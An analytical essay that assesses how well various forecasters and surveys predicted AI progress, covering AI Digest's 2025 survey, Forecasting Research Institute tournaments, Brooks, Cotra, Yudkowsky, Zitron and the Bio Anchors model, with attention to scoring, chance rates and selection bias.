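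There may be little evidence so far that favors one scenario of AI progress over another. Second Thoughts argues that people who expect an explosion of progress and those who expect a more complicated path make similar predictions until AI is very advanced. Lifland thinks useful evidence will appear earlier for those who look carefully, and there is some support for this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. But someone may also expect a long wait because they think benchmarks measure the wrong things, and high scores wouldn't count against that view. Even if events matched *AI 2027* exactly through 2026, most of them would also fit rival scenarios in which nothing like its 2027 ever happens.

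## What complete sets of AI forecasts show

Nobody collected the other AI scenarios of 2021, but several groups have collected complete sets of shorter forecasts on questions fixed before anyone knew the answers. If the organisers publish every result, readers know how many forecasts were made, and neither admirers nor critics can leave out the ones they don't like. When many people answer the same questions, a grader can also compare the forecasters without adjusting for how hard each person's questions were.

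A fixed list still has weaknesses. Whoever writes the questions decides how easy they are. The outcomes of questions about AI also tend to share causes, so eleven questions provide far fewer than eleven independent tests.

### 421 people on the year 2025

In late 2024, AI Digest, a website with a newsletter about AI, opened a survey with eleven questions about the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, reports that 421 people took part. Most had heard of the survey through the newsletter or on X, and they were not a cross-section of experts. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, twelve years earlier than the median in AI Impacts' survey of researchers that December. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that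 such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

The starting values below include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which was announced while the survey was open. The last column shows the median participant's predicted rise divided by the actual rise.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Predicted rise / actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
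| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

The participants expected a great deal of progress, and on all six questions their median was closer to the outcome than a forecast of no change would have been. The two best matches are less impressive than they look. For FrontierMath, the median was about 30% too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered after it. The overall median of 40% was nearly perfect partly because these errors cancelled out. For RE-Bench, the outcome is one model's score on five of the seven problems, and stronger,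 untested models might have done better.

A different crowd did much worse on FrontierMath. At one point, 15 forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had a median forecast of 65.7% for the question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). Even their lower quartile, 52%, was well above the outcome.

Participants' revenue forecasts were far too low partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. It listed current revenue as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that was from August, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants said they expected revenue to double or triple. Starting from the correct figure would have helped, but even tripling it gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low because revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Participants overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of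 Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median participant gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, and the organisers voided a fourth question, on persuasion. The three medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Three decisions by one company are too few to judge the forecasters by, but Epoch AI found an error in the reasoning behind the 30%. Many participants argued that models would struggle to devise novel threats, which seems to have been right, but they didn't expect that a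 model could also reach the high level by giving useful help to someone with basic training.

More than a third of those who answered the numerical questions also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. About 77% of these ranges contained it, which is close to calibrated, but the share was 87% for SWE-bench and only 58% for revenue. The 906 ranges are also not independent tests, because they were checked against only seven outcomes.

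People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate at predicting 2025 benchmark results as people who expected them later. On AI Digest's scale, where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2 and higher is better, the first group averaged −0.01 and the second 0.06. Two equally accurate groups would differ by at least that much by chance about 39% of the time. These scores are therefore no reason to favor either short or long timelines.

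### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes a tournament that began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, recruited 169 participants, including experts in relevant fields and superforecasters, people with very good records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

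Both groups were surprised by AI. The table shows the probability each gave to results that AI went on to achieve.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
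| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four results depended on the same improvement in language models, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters'. A single surprise that the experts gave a 25% chance and the superforecasters 10% favours the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

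The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. So they did not underestimate technology in general. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual members of both groups did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that such rules suit many of the questions, which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. The accuracy of such rules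 is a useful substitute for a chance rate, because it is how well someone could have done without thinking about the subject.

The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-run dangers deserve more trust. It compared each person's short-run accuracy with their estimates of risk by 2100 and found that all the correlations were close to zero, meaning the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others.

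*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, in which 339 experts make checkable forecasts about AI every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

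One reader objected that the hard set contained only 15 problems. When the institute asked the question, each of the four best models had solved one problem, and between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than the earlier models had solved between them, which is a smaller advance than a jump from 7% to 33% suggests. The objection is a good reason not to read too much into the size of the jump. The forecast is still wrong, because the question was about the best score by the end of 2026, which can no longer be below 33%.

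According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best AI model's time horizon on METR's tasks, at 80% success, was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, whose time horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

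Both questions ask for the best result by a certain date, so reports partway through the year can reveal only underestimates, however good the panel is. The same is true of milestones that arrive early. The 2022 tournament is stronger evidence that forecasters underestimated AI, because the institute scored every question that had resolved, although only a gold medal could have resolved the Olympiad question so soon.

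Reports can also misstate what a panel predicted. The institute's launch report presented 23% as the experts' probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute had actually asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario, so anyone grading the reported forecast would have judged the experts on a question they weren't asked. The institute corrected the wording after readers complained in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

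### Lists that their authors grade

The State of AI Report (2026) is an annual review of the field. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. Of the 69 predictions graded since 2018, the report counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. Only 2 of the latest 10 predictions were hits, compared with 31 of the previous 59.

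The paper rightly rejects a coin flip as the benchmark, since most of its predictions concern unusual events, but it doesn't offer a better one. Getting 33 predictions right would be an excellent record if someone with no insight would have got 20% right, or about 14, but an ordinary one if they would have got 45% right, or 31.

The share of predictions that came true is hard to guess from the full list in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), because some were much riskier than others. The report made safe predictions in 2018, that a lab in China would make a significant research breakthrough, and in 2024, that NVIDIA's challengers would fail to make a meaningful dent in its position. It also made a riskier prediction in 2024, that a major machine-learning conference or workshop would accept a paper generated by an AI system, and a workshop did so within the year.

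Some of the hits are doubtful. In 2021 the authors predicted that a small model would match the best score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, with a tenth of the parameters. The model they cite scored 89.53% against 90.88% and had about a fifth of the parameters, so it met neither condition. In 2023 they predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the top 10 of the American singles chart or a Spotify hit list. They marked this as a hit because one song "already did this" and another had reached number 27 in Germany. If the first song did it before the prediction, the claim was already true when they made it, and the second song doesn't satisfy the claim.

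Counting both as misses would lower the hit rate only from 48% to 45%, so generous grading matters less here than the lack of a chance rate to compare it with. The authors can also grade strictly. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the American trade war with China. They still count this as a miss because it hadn't happened within a year, though chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022.

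Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who entered AI research in 1976, published his list of predictions on January 1, 2018 and promised to review it every year until 2050. Many readers at the time thought the predictions were very pessimistic. The first review was *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). In the eighth, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks concludes that the predictions have held up well but were "a little too optimistic".

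Most of Brooks's predictions are that something will not happen before a given year. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) includes 18 predictions about cars. Brooks gave an earliest year for 15 of them and said the other three events would not happen before 2050. He also gave a latest year for only one of the 18. A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than 2027" is correct whether the event happens in 2027, in 2060 or never. Brooks said that electric cars would not make up 30% of American car sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5%. He was right, but he would have been just as right if he had expected a share of 29% or zero.

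The predictions still have some value. Brooks recalls that some people took offence at the one about electric cars, which suggests that well-informed readers in 2018 might have given it a fairly low chance. His list is good evidence that he resisted enthusiasm for several technologies that came late, but much weaker evidence that he can tell when something will arrive. Only one of his predictions about cars had two dates. It was that a major city would reserve an area for driverless cars no earlier than 2027 and by 2031. Brooks considers the first date safe and the second "in grave danger".

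Brooks's prediction closest to today's AI was that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models, which won general acceptance in 2023, as that next big thing, but admits he was lucky with the year and had no idea what it would be. A strict grader might not count them, because they are a form of deep learning.

Brooks has also added a category, "hemming and hawing", for events that seem to have happened but in his view differ from what people had promised. Waymo's taxis, for example, have no driver on board, but remote staff can tell them what to do. The difference is real, and Brooks explains it at length, but he introduced the category after seeing the taxis. It helps protect from being judged wrong his prediction that no driverless taxi would take passengers between arbitrary places in a major American city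 before 2032. However, he decided to count taxis with remote staff for his prediction that such services would not reach 50 big cities before 2028.

Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey, although she predicted revenue of only about $17 billion. Her list for 2026 gives probabilities, so readers can see how confident she was in each claim. In January 2026, she named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones at about 20%. If she is well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the first five and one of the second five. Her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), gave interim grades as of August 13.

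| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | Done | A new card-based strategy game, as well as a top player | Not done |
| Organising | A child's birthday party | Unclear | A wedding with 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute story | Not yet | A film of festival standard, over ten minutes long | Not done |
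| Making games | A simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | An excellent text game or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | A paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra thinks AI has managed the mathematics paper "in spirit", because it has settled more than a dozen open questions, but critics doubt that it can explain its results well enough to write the paper alone. If that paper and the visual novel count as done and nothing else changes by December, AI will have managed three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Her Brier score would then be 0.22, not much better than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50% for every task. If AI also manages the party and the four-minute video, her score would be 0.10. If her probabilities were well calibrated, her expected score would be 0.16, so a grade given in August could be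 too generous or too harsh.

She also judges that AI is reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than she expected. The number of tasks AI had mastered by mid-August isn't enough to show this, because the result also depends on when she expected progress. If AI's chance of mastering each remaining task stayed the same from week to week, her probabilities would imply about three of the easier tasks and 0.6 of the harder ones by then, close to what she found. If she had expected most of the progress late in the year, the same number would be ahead of schedule. She warns that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

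### Bold individuals and cautious panels

A yearly collection on LessWrong gives a very different impression from the institute's surveys. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor calls the material a "convenience sample" of public predictions, with a preference for specific and near-term ones. Of twelve predictions about 2025, Taylor grades one as correct, one as partly correct and the other ten as false, mostly false or probably false. Nine of those ten overestimated what AI would do. One person predicted that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but the best score Taylor found was 37.2%. Another expected the AI agent Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement.

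The tenth was Taylor's own, which underestimated language models. The correct one came from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who said that no single system would manage more than four tasks on a list of difficult ones. Taylor points out that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI, so one correct prediction in twelve can't be taken as the hit rate of AI commentators in general. A reader suggested using a program to collect every checkable prediction by about a hundred well-known commentators, which would at least give a total to compare the correct predictions against.

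Well-known forecasters can overestimate AI progress even when their group as a whole underestimates it. Suppose 100 people forecast a benchmark score, their answers follow a bell curve with a median of 40% and a standard deviation of 15 points, and the actual score is 50%. The median is ten points too low, and about three-quarters of the group guessed too low. But the ten highest forecasts are all too high, at about 59% or more. If the press and social media mostly repeat those ten, readers will think forecasters exaggerate or are too timid depending on whether they see only those forecasts or only the median.

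Real panels vary at least this much. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. On the LiveCodeBench question, the median expert expected 33% by 2030, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. Nearly all of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what AI company leaders say about imminent superintelligence, so the panel could be too cautious while the leaders are too bold.

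The two kinds of forecast also often cover different things. Panels mostly undershot on test scores, which AI companies work hard to raise. Taylor's sample includes claims about replacing workers and reaching human-level intelligence, which require much more than high test scores. Revenue is an exception, because it is a real-world outcome that even AI Digest's enthusiastic participants underestimated, expecting only about half of what the companies earned.

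The direction of the error has also varied. A 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions found weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress, the opposite of what the Forecasting Research Institute found later. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) cites that analysis and reports that 69 of the 111 AI questions Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019 had clear answers by June 2023. Superforecasters' views have shifted too. In 2022 they gave AI's achievements much lower probabilities than the experts did, but in the spring of 2026 their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, two years before the experts'.

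Anyone who claims that "forecasters" underestimate AI therefore needs to specify which forecasters, questions and years. Even then, correcting the next forecast by a fixed amount is risky. Someone who had learned from the 2022 tournament that panels are too cautious might have added ten percentage points to each of AI Digest's medians for 2025. That would have brought the Cybench and OSWorld forecasts closer to the outcomes, but it would have made an almost perfect FrontierMath forecast nine points too high and raised the SWE-bench forecast, which was already too high, to 98%.

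## How far a track record should change whom we believe

Instead of correcting every forecast by the same amount, a reader could give more weight to the forecasters with the best records. To get from "she was right before" to "I should believe her now", the reader has to accept four premises:

1. The predictions the reader knows about are a fair sample of all those she made.
2. She got them right through skill rather than luck.
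3. The skill carries over to the new question.
4. Her record adds something to her arguments, which the reader may be able to check directly.

Anyone who uses a bad record to dismiss a forecaster needs the same premises, with poor judgement in place of skill.

### Yudkowsky's misses

In 2022, Yudkowsky began to say publicly that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, was virtually certain to kill everyone. The researcher Ben Garfinkel thought that some newcomers were more frightened than they needed to be, partly because they trusted Yudkowsky so much. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk more than they would to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time.

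Garfinkel considers two of his six examples fairly clear. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that powerful nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001, he apparently expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

The other examples depend more on the reader's own views. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement, with little computing power, finding deep insights and writing an AI that could then improve itself. AI progress since then has relied on huge amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side better, although Hanson also praised a project that now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel adds that Yudkowsky overrated some arguments for AI risk and doesn't seem to have publicly taken account of his mistakes.

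Garfinkel calls his examples of Yudkowsky's failed predictions "cherry-picked" and says that a fuller review would surely make a better impression. He thinks picking out failures is normally wrong, but fair when the person is already highly respected and often draws attention to his successes. This is a reasonable way to correct an inflated reputation, but a list of failures doesn't show how often Yudkowsky is right.

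A few misses count more against a forecaster who claims to be nearly certain. A calibrated forecaster who gives 99% each time should expect two misses in about 200 predictions. But in the passages Garfinkel quotes, Yudkowsky called the nanotechnology date "my own guess" and gave a fifteen-year range for AI, so he didn't state his clearest misses with anything like 99% confidence. Garfinkel's best answer is that Yudkowsky founded an organisation and spent years of his career acting on these beliefs, which people rarely do for a casual guess.

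Yudkowsky was about twenty in 1999, but Garfinkel still considers the nanotechnology case relevant because it closely resembles the current prediction that a new technology will soon kill everyone. When Garfinkel later wrote that Yudkowsky had made a dramatic prediction at each stage of his career, a reader pointed out that both clear examples came from the same early stage.

After the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that the post had done too little to support its conclusion about deference. He also explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists, formed the impression that a series of overconfident beliefs had guided Yudkowsky's work, and picked the examples that came to mind first. Examples that someone remembers because they fit an impression are weak evidence for that impression.

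### Originality and reliable probabilities

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a different objection in the comments. He wrote that breaking new ground is very different from forecasting next year's events, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Many people have no embarrassing misses because they never made a big claim. Ngo would give more weight to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views than to almost anyone else's, but would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence.

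Garfinkel replied that even if Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker, his probabilities don't necessarily deserve unusual weight. The first person to take seriously the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory may not be the best judge of whether it did. Pioneers may be attached to their ideas, and some were early only because they needed less evidence than other people, like the forecaster in the inflation example who took every hint at face value. All else equal, Garfinkel would still defer somewhat more to pioneers.

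Ngo and Garfinkel agree that Yudkowsky is overconfident, and their remaining disagreement is mostly about which decisions depend on exact probabilities. Ngo imagines that Yudkowsky gives the key claims behind his research a 90% chance of being true and that other researchers give them 10%. A reader could halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45%, give it 30% of the weight and give the other researchers the remaining 70%, which yields 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 20%. Listening to Yudkowsky would then double the estimate from 10%, and with it the estimated value of funding his research. Ngo thinks a factor of two seldom decides whether to fund something so uncertain.

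Rohin Shah, another researcher, answered with a case where the probability matters far more. Suppose a donor is choosing between work on AI and work to prevent pandemics that could cause human extinction. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing the pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one future out of 10,000. If the risk from AI is 50%, preventing the pandemic makes a lasting difference in half of them. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand, and Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was around 95%. Even at 95%, pandemic prevention would be worth only a tenth as much as at 50%.

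Ngo has the better argument about which ideas deserve attention, because a person with many bad ideas and one very important one can be worth reading. But a donor like Shah's needs an accurate probability, and originality doesn't make a probability more accurate.

### The olympiad wager

Yudkowsky has one well-documented success against a respected rival. In late 2021, he and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discussed whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16% and Christiano 8%. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records both forecasts and what each result would mean.

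In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the company tested the model under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Google DeepMind announced its own gold soon afterwards. Christiano confirmed that the question had resolved in Yudkowsky's favour.

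Christiano had said that a gold medal for an AI would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit". A bit is a factor of two, and Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, since both men had expected that outcome. By this rule, a reader who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano originally put this in the main text of the post but moved it to a footnote and softened it, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question. One commenter considered a factor of 1.05 more sensible.

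Yudkowsky gave the gold medal at least a 16% chance, and it would be a stretch to call that predicting it. If we take his forecast as 16%, his Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, both much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. Soon after the post appeared, a trader on Manifold reported betting the price of a similar question down from 58% to 40%. The market was new and behaved oddly, so its price is a rough guide at best, but a forecaster who had said 40% would have scored 1.3 bits better than Yudkowsky on a logarithmic score.

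The wager is also weak evidence about who is right on the dangers of AI. Christiano wrote beforehand that it was mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. The wager had little bearing on whether AI progress would be gradual, a major disagreement between them. They had looked for other bets, including on claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement of that kind that would resolve "before the end of days". If someone sees only an even chance that success on this question carries over to predicting catastrophe, one bit of credit raises Yudkowsky's share of their trust from 50% to about 58%, rather than to 67%.

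Christiano said in advance that he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff in AI abilities from 30% to 50%. The first change doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3. Few forecasters say beforehand how much a result would change their other predictions, though doing so makes it harder for them to decide afterwards that a surprise was irrelevant.

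Even so, the medal may have been weaker evidence than he expected. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that both companies' models solved the same five of the six problems. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. With a different set of problems, the same models might have missed gold.

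### A sceptic's record

Luu also examined a sceptic's record in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), choosing the writer he considers the most widely cited AI sceptic he has seen. He had read whole books for his study of futurists, but here he asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without requesting good or bad ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He removed predictions that ChatGPT seemed to have misread, that could never be proved false, or that were almost certain to come true.

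Luu found that Zitron had generally been wrong, and that his reasoning was wrong too. In November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue rose 22% that year and another 22% in 2025. He also said Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should lose his job. Luu says Gemini reached 750 million users by the end of the year.

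Several objections to gradings of optimists also apply here. Nobody knows how ChatGPT chose the list, and it may have favoured statements that became notorious because they failed. Luu had good reason to remove predictions that were bound to come true, but doing so lowers the hit rate. For example, Zitron wrote that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. A critic on Reddit counted this as a failed prediction of collapse. Luu rejected that reading but left the prediction out of his own grading, since a company that spends more than it earns can hardly do anything else.

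Luu also uses Zitron's insults to guess how confident he was, and puts his confidence in some predictions at 99.9999% or higher. A Brier score based on such guesses would mean little, because a joke about firing an executive can't be reliably turned into a probability. Luu graded alone, says he found the material exhausting and thinks his post almost certainly contains several errors, so a second, more patient grader would have been useful.

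A sceptic's record can also mislead in a way that an optimist's can't. Until human-level AI arrives, a prediction that it will come by a given year can only be shown wrong, but a prediction that it will never come can't be shown right at any date. Zitron has predicted that it will never come, and now makes fewer dated predictions about when the AI boom will end. Luu was right not to score undated claims, but his grades therefore omit some of the larger claims.

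These weaknesses would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted a percentage, but they matter less for the examples above, because a company whose revenue is growing by 22% a year isn't dying in any ordinary sense. Some of Zitron's defenders say that he isn't wrong, just early. Kurzweil's claim that he meant decades is much the same defence and has the same weakness.

Zitron's repeated claims that AI had stopped improving are good reason to doubt him the next time he says so. They are weaker evidence about whether investors will get their money back, which depends on prices and costs as well as model quality. Luu reports that Zitron's financial predictions have failed too, but a rise in Meta's revenue doesn't show that its spending on AI will pay off. Zitron's record also can't be used against sceptics in general, because Luu chose him for how often people cite him, and fame was a poor sign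 of accuracy among Tetlock's experts.

### "Right a lot"

Dylan Matthews argues the opposite, that a group's successes are a reason to trust it. In 2015 he attended a conference of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their money or careers, and complained in Vox that worries about AI were distracting them from poverty and animal welfare. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) says he was clearly wrong to dismiss them. He now has "much, much more" trust in the people who were predicting transformative AI and its dangers over a decade ago.

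Part of Matthews's evidence is what happened to people he met at the conference. Chris Olah went on to co-found Anthropic, Amanda Askell shaped the personality of its model Claude, and Buck Shlegeris founded the safety group Redwood Research. These careers are impressive, but they make an odd track record. Matthews remembers these three among the many people he met, and two of them weren't yet working on AI safety full-time. People who join or found AI companies also help bring about the progress they expect, so its arrival isn't purely a test of foresight. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a reply by henryaj, suggests that the prediction did harm, but that is a criticism of its effects, not its accuracy.

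Matthews also cites forecasts by Cotra and Peter Wildeford, both from the same circle, who predicted 2025 very well except that they set AI revenue much too low. Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of AI infrastructure investment for 2026, and Matthews says the world is on track for $650 to 700 billion, which is 25 to 35% more. Aschenbrenner was therefore right about the surge but underestimated its size.

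This is better evidence, but it still comes from the group's successful members. Cotra came third in a survey that 421 people took. A fair test would also include members of the group who finished near the bottom, and Yudkowsky's AI dates from 2001, since he was predicting transformative AI long before 2015. Matthews partly answers this objection by linking to a study of the Extropians, an earlier circle of futurists whose speculation went badly wrong, and by stressing that the people he now trusts disagree a great deal.

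His conclusion is also more modest than his title. In 2015 he would have dismissed outright a prediction that the economy will grow by 30% a year, and he is still extremely sceptical of such predictions now. A reader who raises their estimate of a claim's probability from one in a thousand to one in twenty has changed their mind considerably but still thinks the claim is probably false. The essay supports that sort of change fairly well. Small, unfashionable groups are sometimes right when large institutions show no concern, and one important case is enough to show that the institutions' silence was a bad reason to dismiss the group.

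Matthews tells his readers that he now works for the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The job gives him a reason to think well of the people he praises, but he also had reasons not to admit publicly that he had been wrong.

### What went wrong in Bio Anchors

Cotra predicted 2025 benchmarks successfully, but a much more influential forecast of hers now looks too slow. Her 2020 report *Biological Anchors* estimated when AI would match human abilities, with a central date in the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes this date as no longer plausible. The 2050s are still far away, so the forecast is technically censored (its outcome is not yet known), but several parts of the calculation can already be compared with what happened.

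The model estimates how much computation it would take to train such an AI and how fast developers are approaching that amount. Cotra based the amount on several biological comparisons, such as the computing capacity of the human brain. For the speed, she calculated growth in "effective" computation by multiplying growth in spending by improvements in the price of computing and in algorithms. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware.

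The analyst John Crox later compared these assumptions, and those of a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, with measurements by Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices. But they left out the growing length of training runs and assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when they actually improved by about 200%. As a result, they expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

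A simplified version of the model illustrates the effect on the date. Suppose effective computation has to grow a trillionfold, roughly the gap the retrospective describes. A forecast of 3.6-fold growth with 1.3-fold progress in algorithms implies about 2.8-fold growth on the hardware side. Raising algorithmic progress to 3.0-fold while keeping hardware growth the same gives 8.3-fold growth overall.

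| Assumptions | Growth in effective computation per year | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| As measured | 10.7-fold | 12 |

One wrong number accounts for nearly all of the error in this example. Someone who graded only the final date would learn that Cotra had been too cautious and might discount all her reasoning about AI. Grading the components also shows which number to replace, and that she was right about the enormous increase in spending on data centres and about AI progress coming largely from computation. When Crox put the measured figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030. The retrospective notes that this matches current opinion, but current opinion draws on many of the same trends, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

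Readers in 2020 could have seen that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was weak without knowing anything about her record. She wrote that she had spent the least time on it, and she relied mainly on one paper about image recognition. That paper found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than that because she thought a narrow, well-defined task might be unusually easy to improve on. Later research suggested that progress is faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found.

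The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this weakness at the time, but only in passing. His main objection was that the model depended on Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, but this dependence turned out not to matter much. Around 2022, with two more years of data, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain quantities. The model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

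Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's whole method and expected AI sooner than she did. If graders looked only at the date, he would seem to have beaten her. But he also expected a new approach to AI to make her calculations irrelevant, and according to the retrospective, that hasn't happened so far. His broader argument was that AI would arrive earlier either because existing methods worked quickly or because researchers would find better ones. That has held up better than his doubts about measuring progress in computation. Readers deciding whom to trust on the next question would want to know whether it resembles what he got right or what he got wrong.

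When a reader can check an argument, the record of the person making it should count for less. A reader who has already accepted a faster rate of algorithmic progress based on the measurements shouldn't move further towards Hobbhahn's views because he predicted it. That would count the same evidence twice. Records are most useful for judgements the reader can't reconstruct, such as how much to adjust a number when the data come from a different task, though these are also the hardest judgements to grade.

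### From benchmarks to catastrophe

Most good track records in AI forecasting come from questions about test scores a year ahead, and it is far from clear that accuracy on those questions carries over to forecasts of catastrophe. The Bio Anchors model at least estimates something people disagree about, which is when transformative AI will arrive.

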